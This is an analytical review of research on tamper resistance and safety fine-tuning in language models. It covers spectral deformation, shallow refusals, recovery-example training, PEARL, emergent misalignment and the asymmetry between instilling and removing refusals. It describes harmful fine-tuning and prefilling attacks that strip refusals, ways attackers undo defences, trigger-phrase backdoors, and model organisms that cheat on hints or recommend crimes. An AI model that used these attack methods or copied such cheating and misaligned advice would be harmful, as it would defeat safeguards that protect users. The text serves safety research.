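Rosati and colleagues count a run as diverged when the model's perplexity on ordinary text has doubled. They treat divergence as a success for the defence because it leaves the attacker with a broken model. In one test, they fine-tuned a deformed image generator to restore a Van Gogh style that had been erased from it. With a multiplier of 10,000 in at least 25 layers, the model ended up producing only black images.

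Each entry in their tables gives the number of steps until a run either reached its target or diverged. For strongly deformed models the entry is often 10, because the run had already diverged at the first check, at step 10. Readers who overlook the symbols that mark divergence would think these models were the easiest to change.

In theory, a low enough learning rate would still change a deformed model, given enough steps. In practice, the updates become so small that they have no numerical effect. The change took a few dozen steps before spectral deformation, but afterward the number of steps couldn't be measured at any usable learning rate. This is a serious failure for fine-tuning cost as a measure of complexity, but it doesn't support a claim such as "the refusal took a thousand times as many steps to remove".

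Small multipliers can instead speed training up. In the four-weight model, at a rate of 0.0001, changing A takes about 23,000 steps in the original version but only one after A is rescaled, because the same small update now has a much larger effect. Rosati and colleagues saw this with RepNoise, an earlier defence that they suspect works by flattening the loss. At the lowest learning rate, only 9.8% of a RepNoise model's answers were harmful after 2,597 steps of harmful fine-tuning. After deformation with a multiplier of 1,000, the model passed the 60% target in 40 steps without diverging, compared with 293 steps for an undefended model at the same rate.

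The multiplier can also speed up training with Muon, an optimiser that equalises the size of an update across directions. At the best of three learning rates, recovering biology took an average of 316 steps without deformation and 140 with a multiplier of 1,000, though the runs with the multiplier varied widely. With a multiplier of 100,000, every run diverged. Raising the multiplier can therefore reduce the number of steps needed to change a behaviour and then make that number unmeasurable, even though the multiplier doesn't change the model's answers.

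### Changing which model looks more resistant

Smaller rescalings avoid divergence and produce comparable fine-tuning costs. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested one such rescaling on the models from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, some trained with documents on biological threats and some without.

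Their rescaling acts on attention layers, where the product of a "query" and a "key" determines how much one position in the text draws on another. Multiplying all the query weights by α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves every product unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology questions for 293 steps of plain gradient descent, with three random seeds.

| Model | α | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score on the training questions | Final score on new questions |
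|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Before rescaling, the filtered model takes more steps to train than the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model removes this difference, and rescaling only the unfiltered model reverses it. The unfiltered model can therefore look more resistant than the filtered one, even though it was trained on the documents and rescaling doesn't change its answers.

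Rosati and colleagues' experiment shows that a ranking of two real models by step count can depend on an arbitrary choice about how to write down their weights. Their results do not fully support their broader conclusion, that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once one allows for such rescalings. A model can improve on the training questions by memorising them. On new questions, the unfiltered model in its original form still finished six points ahead of the best filtered version, though the filtered model's scores varied by about five points between seeds. The comparison also sets a favourable version of the filtered model against an unfiltered model that nobody had rescaled to train faster. And the test lasted only 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 10,000.

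The same kind of rescaling can reverse the conclusion drawn from a relearning test. The researchers trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on a classification task and then made it unlearn the task, which lowered its accuracy from 91.7% to about 53%. The unlearned models took an average of 252 steps to recover, while models that had never learned the task needed only 75, so by the usual reasoning unlearning had left nothing useful behind. After rescaling, one of the unlearned models recovered in 25 steps instead of 280, with the same data and the same choice of learning rates, and so seemed to have kept a great deal. The 25 steps come from a single run, and a fair comparison would also rescale the models that had never learned the task, since they might speed up too.

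### Defining cost by the cheapest method

Spectral deformation offers little security against a determined attacker. Rosati and colleagues, who invented it, prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, with an overhead that grows linearly with the model's size. Their theorem covers any defence that slows training by raising curvature through the weights, which is the only way to raise curvature without limit under some standard assumptions about the network's other parts.

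They tested this on a chat model with 360 million parameters after deforming all its layers. With a multiplier α of 100,000, restoring fast training required a model about four times as large as the deformed one. With α at ten million, it required a model about ten times as large. At the higher value, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Multiplying α by a hundred thus little more than doubles the resources the attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods against accidental misuse, not against skilled attackers.

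A defender of the proxy claim can use this theorem to argue that the true cost of changing a disposition is the lowest cost by any method, and that spectral deformation makes only one method worse. Sakamoto and colleagues define the cost of adapting a model this way, as the fewest hours of computing needed by any strategy an attacker could carry out, including time spent searching for good settings. They add that an informed attacker can detect and reverse simple rescalings at negligible extra cost. By their definition, then, rescaling A hardly raises the cost of changing B in the four-weight model.

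The reply deals with the rescaling, but even the most efficient fine-tuning method can need more computation for reasons unrelated to complexity. Sakamoto and colleagues replaced parts of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with stacks of more than a hundred thin layers trained to imitate the originals. The new model behaves much like the old one but is harder to fine-tune. The original matched the new model's best result with about a fifth of the training text and at least 6.4 times less computation. None of the other attacks they tried made it possible to adapt the new model with little computation. The replacement didn't fully preserve the model's function, since accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, so some of the difference might come from the change in behaviour. But much of it comes from the extra memory and computation needed to train through so many layers, which is unrelated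 to how long a description the behaviour needs.

One could avoid this by defining cost as the fewest bits any method needs, instead of the fewest hours. But complexity here means that number of bits, so the claim that cost tracks complexity would be true by definition. It would no longer be a claim about fine-tuning, which would give only one of many upper bounds on that number.

Later work by Rosati and colleagues shows that if a quantity stays the same under function-preserving changes to a model, any minimum training time it implies must also hold for the fastest-training equivalent of that model. Complexity is very nearly such a quantity. A complex disposition could therefore guarantee slow fine-tuning only if every equivalent version of the model were slow to train, and timing only the released version can't establish that.

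The easiest way to raise output B from 1 to 1.01 in the four-weight model is to set b₁ to 1.01 directly, without training. Specifying that edit takes the same few bits before and after rescaling A, whereas gradient descent takes seven steps before and 23,000 after.

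## Safety training that reaches beyond the first few words of an answer

Rescaling a model leaves its outputs unchanged on every input. Another way to harden a model is to train it on partly written answers that have already begun to go wrong, which ordinary safety training never includes. This changes the model's behaviour, mainly on inputs of that kind, and can make good behaviour much harder to remove. It is less clear that this training makes the disposition more complex, and it may even make it simpler.

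### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on the request and the answer so far. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens. (Qi later led the study that repeated the attacks on TAR.) The paper calls this pattern shallow safety alignment. It compares a Llama 2 chat model and a Gemma chat model with the pretrained models behind them, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each position in an answer, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the chat model's predictions and those of its pretrained model. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the chat model's next token using the pretrained model's predictions. The divergence was far higher for the first few tokens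 than for later ones.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and these openings account for most of its safety. The pretrained Llama, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful openings made the chat model less safe. It continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40.

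Ordinary safety training does little to shape an answer beyond its opening words. The example refusals people write don't begin by complying, and once reinforcement learning has taught a model to open with a refusal, the model rarely produces a bad start that training could penalise. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. After the words "I cannot", a pretrained model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so the later tokens leave little error to correct. They prove that if the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is at most proportional to √ε. This makes the gradient small when the model is nearly certain, but real models are less certain than that. In two pretrained Llama models, the average probability rose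 sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow safety training to gradients that concentrate on early tokens, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

Shallow refusals take very little fine-tuning to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples in batches of 64. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The error and the gradients were largest on the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

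### Recovery examples and a constrained loss

To train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples". Each consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, which often interrupts the answer mid-sentence. The model learns to produce only the refusal. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless requests to preserve its other behaviour. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the new model continued the harmful answer only 4.5% of the time.

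Their other method leaves the model alone and changes the loss that fine-tuning minimises. Let r be the probability that the model now gives a training token, divided by the probability that it gave the token before fine-tuning. The constrained loss multiplies the token's usual gradient by

weight = 2 ÷ (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more likely, the weight shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 if β is 2, but 0.89 if β is 0.1. Fine-tuning can therefore hardly change the opening of an answer, though it can change the rest.

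The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers after fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model, ordinary loss | Model trained on recovery examples, ordinary loss | Original model, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 examples of an absolutely obedient persona | 79.5 | 53.9 | 8.1 |
| Harmful answers after a trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
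| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Recovery examples almost prevented the accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning but helped much less against deliberate attacks. Each row compares models given the same amount of fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these figures how many more harmful examples an attacker would need to reach 88.9%.

The constrained loss has a much larger effect, but it provides no evidence about the complexity of refusal, because the model is the same in the first and last columns. It suits a company that controls the loss because customers fine-tune the model through its service. Someone who has the weights would use the ordinary loss. The 4.6% figure also depends on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this, the figure was 29.1%, and with β at 0.1 for every token it was 86.2%. Refusal can therefore look fragile or durable with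 the same weights and data, depending on the loss and training settings.

### Reinforcement learning from half-written bad answers

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of recovery further. It uses model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study a known fault.

One organism cheats by following hints. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a senior researcher had given the answer as E. To measure cheating, they took the questions the model answers correctly without a hint and counted how often it switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added. Fine-tuning raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

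The other model organism, GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. If a user says they are bored, for example, such a model might suggest taking expired medicines. A second language model classified 29.5% of the organism's answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned.

He and colleagues then tried to suppress each fault. For the cheating model, they used 1,000 questions with misleading hints, paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. For the broad fault there was no cue to target, so they used 500 general safety questions with good answers. Supervised suppression fine-tunes the model on the good answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning, here a method called GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and scores each one against the others:

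advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers that earn more reward than expected more likely and the others less likely. Once a model mostly behaves well, nearly all its answers earn the same reward, so it has little left to learn from. It also rarely starts to misbehave, so it gets little practice at recovering.

Their own method, PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), puts the model into those states:

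1. Collect bad answers from the organism before suppression.
2. For each question, cut two bad answers off at random points.
3. Have the model write several continuations of each, as well as several answers from scratch.
4. Score only the new text, and compare continuations only with others from the same starting point.

Suppose the cheating model writes four continuations of an answer that has begun to follow the hint. One recovers and gives the true answer, for a reward of +1, and three give the planted answer, for −1 each. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the recovery an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so one success in four is enough to push the model firmly towards recovering. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) had already used reinforcement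 learning to train models to override bad reasoning planted in their answers.

He and colleagues tested how long the suppression lasted by retraining each model on the data that had caused the misalignment. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B during retraining on insecure code. Both reinforcement-learning models had a short period of supervised suppression first.

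| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| Supervised suppression | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| Supervised recovery examples | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

PEARL's advantage held on 48 other questions and with other models as judges. On those questions, its figure after 18,000 examples was 2.0%, compared with 10.4% for supervised suppression. In retraining on insecure code, PEARL stayed ahead at learning rates from a quarter to five times the original, whereas much of TAR's apparent protection had disappeared at higher rates. Damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the result, since the PEARL model scored 53.3% on exam questions, close to the original model's 55.2%.

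### What the extra durability measures

We can turn these figures into a fine-tuning cost by choosing a target, such as 6% misaligned answers. The model with supervised suppression passed that level within 2,000 examples, and the one with ordinary reinforcement learning passed it between 12,000 and 18,000. The PEARL model hadn't reached it after 18,000, so it needed at least nine times as many examples as the model with supervised suppression. The ratio in bits is unknown, because the 18,000 examples were three passes over the same 6,000, and more passes might have reached the target with no new data.

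Some of the difference comes from the amount of reinforcement learning. PEARL starts from three places, so it generates three times as many answers per question as the ordinary method. When He and colleagues gave both methods 24 answers per question and left out the supervised stage, misalignment after 18,000 examples was 1.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.12% with PEARL. With these changes, ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well as the version of PEARL in the table.

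Seeing bad starts in training was not enough by itself to make a model withstand retraining. The model trained on supervised recovery examples saw bad answers cut off in the same way as PEARL's, each followed by a fixed correcting sentence and a good answer. Before retraining, it behaved about as well as the PEARL model on ordinary questions, but after retraining on 18,000 examples it did hardly better than the model trained with plain supervised suppression. The two models may differ in how well they recover from bad starts, which ordinary questions don't test. If they recover equally well, something else must explain why the PEARL model withstands retraining better.

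The original model is also an imperfect control, because it had not had the extra safety training. It became misaligned faster than any model in the table that had gone through suppression, so PEARL did more than return the organism to its starting point. A closer control would be a model that had the extra safety training but was never trained on insecure code.

Retraining on insecure code is also an indirect way to produce harmful advice. PEARL may limit how far the effects of the code spread to other topics, and someone who trained the model on harmful advice itself might succeed much sooner. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about how fast such changes appear to happen. A few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once in its experiments, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, models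 could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behavior.

Retraining the cheating organism is more direct because the data contain the cheating itself, and PEARL's advantage was smaller there. After 2,000 examples, GPT-OSS-20B cheated on 21.8% of questions with PEARL and 35.5% with supervised suppression. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised suppression lasted longer. Both methods were at about 7.5% after 500 examples, but after 2,000 the model with supervised suppression cheated much less. He and colleagues suggest that supervised training benefits from data that target a narrow cue directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because PEARL lasted longer on GPT-OSS-20B with the same kind of data. If durability indicated complexity, PEARL would have taught GPT-OSS-20B a more complex disposition than supervised suppression did, and Qwen3-4B a less complex one. This is possible, because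 complexity depends on the starting model, but there is no independent evidence of it.

### Whether a deeper disposition is more complex

Safety training that reaches beyond the first few words of an answer might make a disposition take more fine-tuning to remove because it changes the model's behaviour, which a function-preserving change can't do. Two models can respond alike to every complete request and still differ when someone else has written the start of the answer. The disposition may therefore have become more or less complex.

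On one reading, a deep refusal is more complex than a shallow one because it covers more cases. A pretrained model tends to continue whatever has been started. A shallow refusal goes against this tendency only at the opening and then relies on it for the rest of the answer, whereas a deep refusal has to go against it at any point in the answer. Describing the deep refusal as a change to the pretrained model would then take more instructions. On this reading, the cost of fine-tuning a refusal away rises with its complexity, as the proxy claim predicts.

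But covering more cases can also shorten a description, by removing an exception. Compare two rules:

- Shallow: refuse a harmful request, unless the answer has already begun to comply.
- Deep: refuse a harmful request.

The shallow rule depends on both the request and the answer so far, while the deep rule depends only on the request. The training in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* seems to push models towards the deep rule. It starts the model's reasoning with unsafe thoughts after a harmful request and overcautious thoughts after a harmless one, then rewards the model for overriding them. A model can do well by judging the request and ignoring those opening thoughts. If the deep rule is shorter, deepening a refusal makes it simpler but harder to fine-tune away, which is the opposite of what the proxy claim implies.

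The weakness of this argument is that it measures the length of the rules in English. Complexity here is relative to a model that already has the capabilities, and such a model continues an answer by default once it has begun. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that the exception in the shallow rule may therefore add no bits.

Even so, the deep rule could be shorter than the shallow one. Either rule could be written as a program that recognises harmful requests and adds "I apologize, but I cannot" to the answer before the pretrained model continues it. The program for the deep rule adds these words to whatever is already there, while the program for the shallow rule must first check that the answer is still empty, which makes it slightly longer. This assumes that the pretrained model would stick to a refusal inserted after a harmful start, which an experimenter would have to test.

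There is better evidence that a deep refusal can't be much more complex than a shallow one. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, worked with the marker that chat software places before each of the model's answers. They found that inserting it again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already written, the chat model Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of requests from one test set. With the marker inserted, it refused 90.8%. A program can do this with a short loop that inserts the marker every 100 tokens, lets the model write up to 20 more, and stops if they contain a refusal. For refusal at about that level,

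complexity of deep refusal ≤ complexity of shallow refusal + length of the loop

where both complexities are measured from the pretrained model. (Joining the two programs may add a few more bits.) This limits how much complexity can rise, but not how much it can fall.

The difference in complexity between the two rules may well be too small to measure. A check for an empty answer or a loop around the model might take tens or hundreds of bits, and a change of programming language could shift the comparison by a similar amount. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones probably takes far more, but both rules require it. If the two complexities are nearly equal, though, a large difference in the fine-tuning needed to remove each rule counts against the claim that this amount is a proxy for complexity.

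Trained models don't follow either rule exactly. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples, which refused 58.1% of the same requests after a 500-token harmful start and refused less often as the start got longer. If its training used starts of up to 100 tokens, as Llama's did, a list of memorised cases should have failed at 500 tokens, while a fully general rule should have worked nearly every time. A tendency that fades with length falls between the two, and may take longer to describe than either. It also took little fine-tuning to remove, since 50 steps on harmless instructions cut refusals after a 100-token harmful start from 90% to 10%.

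### A measurement that could decide

The direct test is to estimate the complexity of both dispositions from the same pretrained weights, using the method that Vergara-Browne and colleagues apply to tasks. The inputs would be harmful and harmless requests, some with no answer yet and some with partial answers of various lengths, both good and bad. One task would score a program on how closely its responses match the shallow model's, and the other on how closely they match the deep model's. The scoring would use the models' actual behaviour because neither model follows its rule exactly. The inputs would include partial answers because the two tasks would be almost the same without them.

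The experimenter would then search equally hard for short programs for each task and plot score against length. If programs for the deep model consistently reached the same score with fewer bits, that would support the view that deepening simplifies a disposition, while if they needed more bits, that would support the view that covering extra cases adds complexity. Both lengths are only upper bounds on the length of the shortest program, so a gap in either direction wouldn't prove either view.

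Per-token KL divergence can't replace this test, although *SAVeR²* (2026) uses it to measure how deep safety training goes. It shows where in an answer two models differ, but summing it over the answer counts the same rule again each time the rule applies. For example, a loop that inserts a marker every 100 tokens can affect 50 places in a long answer and five in a short one, though the loop itself is the same length.

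Even if the deep disposition is more complex, that might not be why it takes longer to remove. The imitation test suggested for TAR could check this. Here, the model with supervised suppression would learn to imitate the PEARL model, on both complete requests and half-written answers, before being retrained on insecure code.

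## Comparing the cost of removing a disposition with the cost of instilling it

Attacks on safeguards measure what it takes to remove a disposition the model already has. The simplicity argument about goals depends instead on how much information training has to put into a model to give it a goal. A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity relates the two, and it implies that removing a disposition can take almost no information, however complex the disposition is. In experiments too, removing a disposition often takes less than instilling it, but not always for the reason the theorem gives.

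### What the chain rule implies

Let A be a model that complies with harmful requests and B a model that refuses them. K(A) is the length of the shortest program that prints A's weights. K(B | A) is the length of the shortest program that prints B's weights given A's, which is the length of the shortest edit that turns A into B.

There are two ways to describe both models together. One can describe A and then the edit that produces B, or describe B and then the edit that produces A. The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity says that the two totals are equal, apart from a small term:

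K(A) + K(B | A) = K(B) + K(A | B)

Rearranging gives

K(B | A) − K(A | B) = K(B) − K(A)

The shortest edit that instils the refusal is longer than the shortest edit that removes it. The difference in bits equals how much more complex B, the model with the refusal, is than A, the model without it.

Suppose the refusal is a separable addition, like a filter added to a finished program, and that describing it takes 40 bits. B is then 40 bits more complex than A, and instilling the refusal takes 40 bits, so by the theorem removing it takes almost none. The same conclusion follows without the theorem, because an instruction to delete the filter is equally short whether the filter has one line or ten thousand.

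| Disposition | Shortest edit to instil it (bits) | Shortest edit to remove it (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 40 | about 0 | 40 |
| Complex addition | 40,000 | about 0 | 40,000 |
| Complex disposition that overwrites a habit of 30,000 bits | 40,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

In the last case, removing the disposition takes a long edit only because the edit has to supply the old habit again, so the edit's length measures the complexity of that habit, not of the disposition.

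The chain rule is a theorem, but applying it here requires two assumptions. The first is that both edits are the shortest possible. Fine-tuning gives only an upper bound on each minimum length, and the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the true difference. If fine-tuning instils a refusal with 30,000 bits of data and removes it with 3,000, the true difference could be anything from −3,000 to 30,000 bits. The second assumption is separability, meaning that a short program can find the disposition in the weights and remove it without damaging anything else.

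The rule's small error term also matters for simple dispositions. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) states the rule with an error of about the logarithm of the larger complexity, and according to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, such logarithmic terms are unavoidable in this form of the rule. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 128 billion bits, the base-2 logarithm of which is about 37. An error of that size could hide a difference of 40 bits, or the 50 bits in Carlsmith's estimate for schemers, but not a difference of 40,000 bits.

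A disposition that takes little fine-tuning to remove could therefore still be arbitrarily complex. Even if 100 training examples can remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, instilling that tendency could have taken any number of bits.

Achille and colleagues designed their distance between tasks to be asymmetric in the same way. Roughly, the distance from one task to another is the complexity of a good solution to the second, given a good solution to the first. They prove that, with enough data, the distance from a pair of tasks to just one of them is at most a constant. The distance from one task to the pair is the complexity that the other task adds. In their estimates for image recognition, the distance from a complex task, such as sorting photographs into 100 categories, to a simple one, such as reading handwritten digits, was always shorter than the reverse.

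Their proof requires each input to carry a label that shows which task it belongs to. Without labels, a part can be more complex than the whole, because picking it out may take a complicated rule. The same problem arises if a developer wants a model to stop refusing medical questions but keep refusing questions about weapons. Deleting all refusals might take a few bits, but deleting only some requires a description of the boundary between the two kinds of questions.

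Losing a disposition also differs from dropping a task, because a model that stops refusing needs another behaviour to replace the refusals. After dropping a task, the model can do anything on those inputs, since nobody tests it on them any more. Removing a disposition takes little fine-tuning only if the model already has a replacement behaviour, which pretraining usually provides in the case of refusals.

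### The pull of earlier training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the most general claim that alignment is easier to undo than to instil. It calls a model elastic if, after alignment training, a simple procedure can return it to near its original behaviour with far less data than the alignment training used.

Their explanation treats a language model as a compressor with limited capacity. The model has to compress all its training data together, so it favours the larger datasets. Suppose it has learned from a large pretraining set and a small alignment set, and someone adds a little new data. Ji and colleagues derive that

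rate at which compression of the alignment data worsens ≈ k × rate at which compression of the pretraining data worsens

where k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. The relation holds up to a constant factor. If pretraining used a million times as much data, the new data would damage what the model learned from alignment about a million times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer one further.

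The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also describes a model that fits all three datasets at once, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and usually includes none of the earlier data. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect alignment to be fragile, but it can't be used to calculate how much fine-tuning is needed to undo it.

In one of two tests of the claim, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each after one third, two thirds and all of the data. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, which continues the alignment, and later versions on answers from earlier ones, which reverses it. The training loss was lower for the reversal in all 27 comparisons, across three models, three datasets and three pairs of versions.

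Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, though the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. The loss is also an imperfect measure of how hard the change is, because it depends partly on how predictable the target answers are. The earlier versions may have written more predictable answers, in which case any model would have had a lower loss on them, regardless of the direction of training.

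The other experiment comes closer to measuring removal cost. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a good behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, and the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

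The models trained on the largest number of good examples changed fastest, which is awkward for the proxy claim. If ten times as many examples instil a more complex disposition, that disposition should have taken more fine-tuning to remove. A defender could reply that extra examples of the same kind strengthen a disposition without making it more complex. That may be right, but then the amount of fine-tuning needed for removal changed for a reason other than complexity.

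Elasticity is also a special case, because the reversal in these experiments always leads back towards the habits of pretraining. The experiments can't show whether removal is easier than instilling in general, or whether a change is easier when it goes back towards what a model learned from more data. The two explanations differ for a disposition that comes from pretraining, such as a tendency to answer insults with insults. The chain rule implies that the shortest edit that removes it still has a length close to zero, if the tendency is separable, while the elasticity argument implies that it should be hard to train away and easy to restore.

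Not all aligned models revert when retrained. After PEARL, which trains a model to recover from half-written bad answers, GPT-OSS-20B hardly became more misaligned over 18,000 retraining examples. So the training method can matter as much as the amount of data to how hard a disposition is to remove.

### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directions inside a single model, without any training. Qwen2.5-7B was given questions with two options, A and B, and was prompted with matching instructions either to answer or to withhold the answer for safety reasons and write "REFUSE". When the model refused, a simple classifier could still identify the correct answer from its internal activity every time.

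The researchers then used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity at a chosen layer and text position from one run into another. If refusal worked like a switch, copying the activity at one position should turn refusal off or on equally well.

When Liu and colleagues copied the last position from the answering run into the refusing run, the model gave the correct answer every time. Copying the same position the other way never produced a refusal, but the model then gave the correct answer only half the time, no better than guessing between two options. When they copied the last three positions in that direction instead, the model stopped answering altogether and refused in 84% of cases.

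As a control, they replaced the instruction to refuse with an instruction to give the wrong letter. Copying a single position was then enough in both directions. Similarly, in Llama-3.1-8B, copying one position produced the wrong letter every time but a refusal in only 17% of cases. The asymmetry therefore doesn't occur with every instruction that overrides the correct answer.

However, the control doesn't show that refusal itself is responsible. The wrong letter is one of the question's two options and "REFUSE" isn't, and making a model leave the two-option format may be harder than making it switch between the options. Liu and colleagues also told the model to write words such as "PASS" or "SKIP", and copying a single position again made it give the correct answer every time. Copying in the reverse direction with those words would be a more informative comparison, because "SKIP" is outside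 the format but isn't a refusal.

Another of their experiments shows that instilling a refusal involves more than stopping an answer. They averaged the difference between the model's activity when refusing and when answering into a single direction, then added it to the answering runs. At a strength of 0.5, the model stopped giving answers, but it took a strength of 2 for it to explicitly refuse in 84% of cases. Someone who defines refusal as "doesn't answer" would therefore report a much lower cost of instilling it than someone who requires a coherent refusal.

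None of these figures measures complexity. A program that restores the refusal could run the model on the refusing prompt and copy three positions, while a program that releases the answer copies one. The two programs differ in length by only a few bits, because the model generates everything they copy. The refusal also came from an instruction rather than from training, and the edits changed the model's activations rather than its weights. The study is evidence that a refusal depends on more of the text than a released answer does, but a disposition that depends on more of the text can still have a short description.

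### A broad change from narrow training

Researchers have used training both to instil and to remove emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that He and colleagues tried to suppress. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same training code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. So the code can't be the whole cause, and what it implies about the person writing it seems to matter too.

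*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment, although a reward contains much less information than a written answer. The paper concludes that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

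They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity made such answers less common. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening just one of these features in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

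A disposition that changes a model's answers on almost any subject may therefore have a short description, given the model. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had 2.1 million features, so specifying one takes about 21 bits. A complete program would also need the feature's direction, which isn't stored in the model, but it may be possible to compute one. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers, preceded by a description of either a reckless speaker or a cautious one, and extracted a small set of directions from the differences in the model's activity. Adding these directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%. A program that stored the descriptions and repeated the calculation would probably be far shorter than 6,000 examples of code.

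Removing emergent misalignment can take very little training. A GPT-4o model became misaligned through training on a dataset of about 6,000 examples of insecure code. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 30 steps on 120 examples of secure code brought it back to 0% misaligned answers. A summary in Wang and colleagues' paper on the same project gives the figure as 200 examples. Instilling the disposition therefore seems to have taken 30 to 50 times as many examples as removing it.

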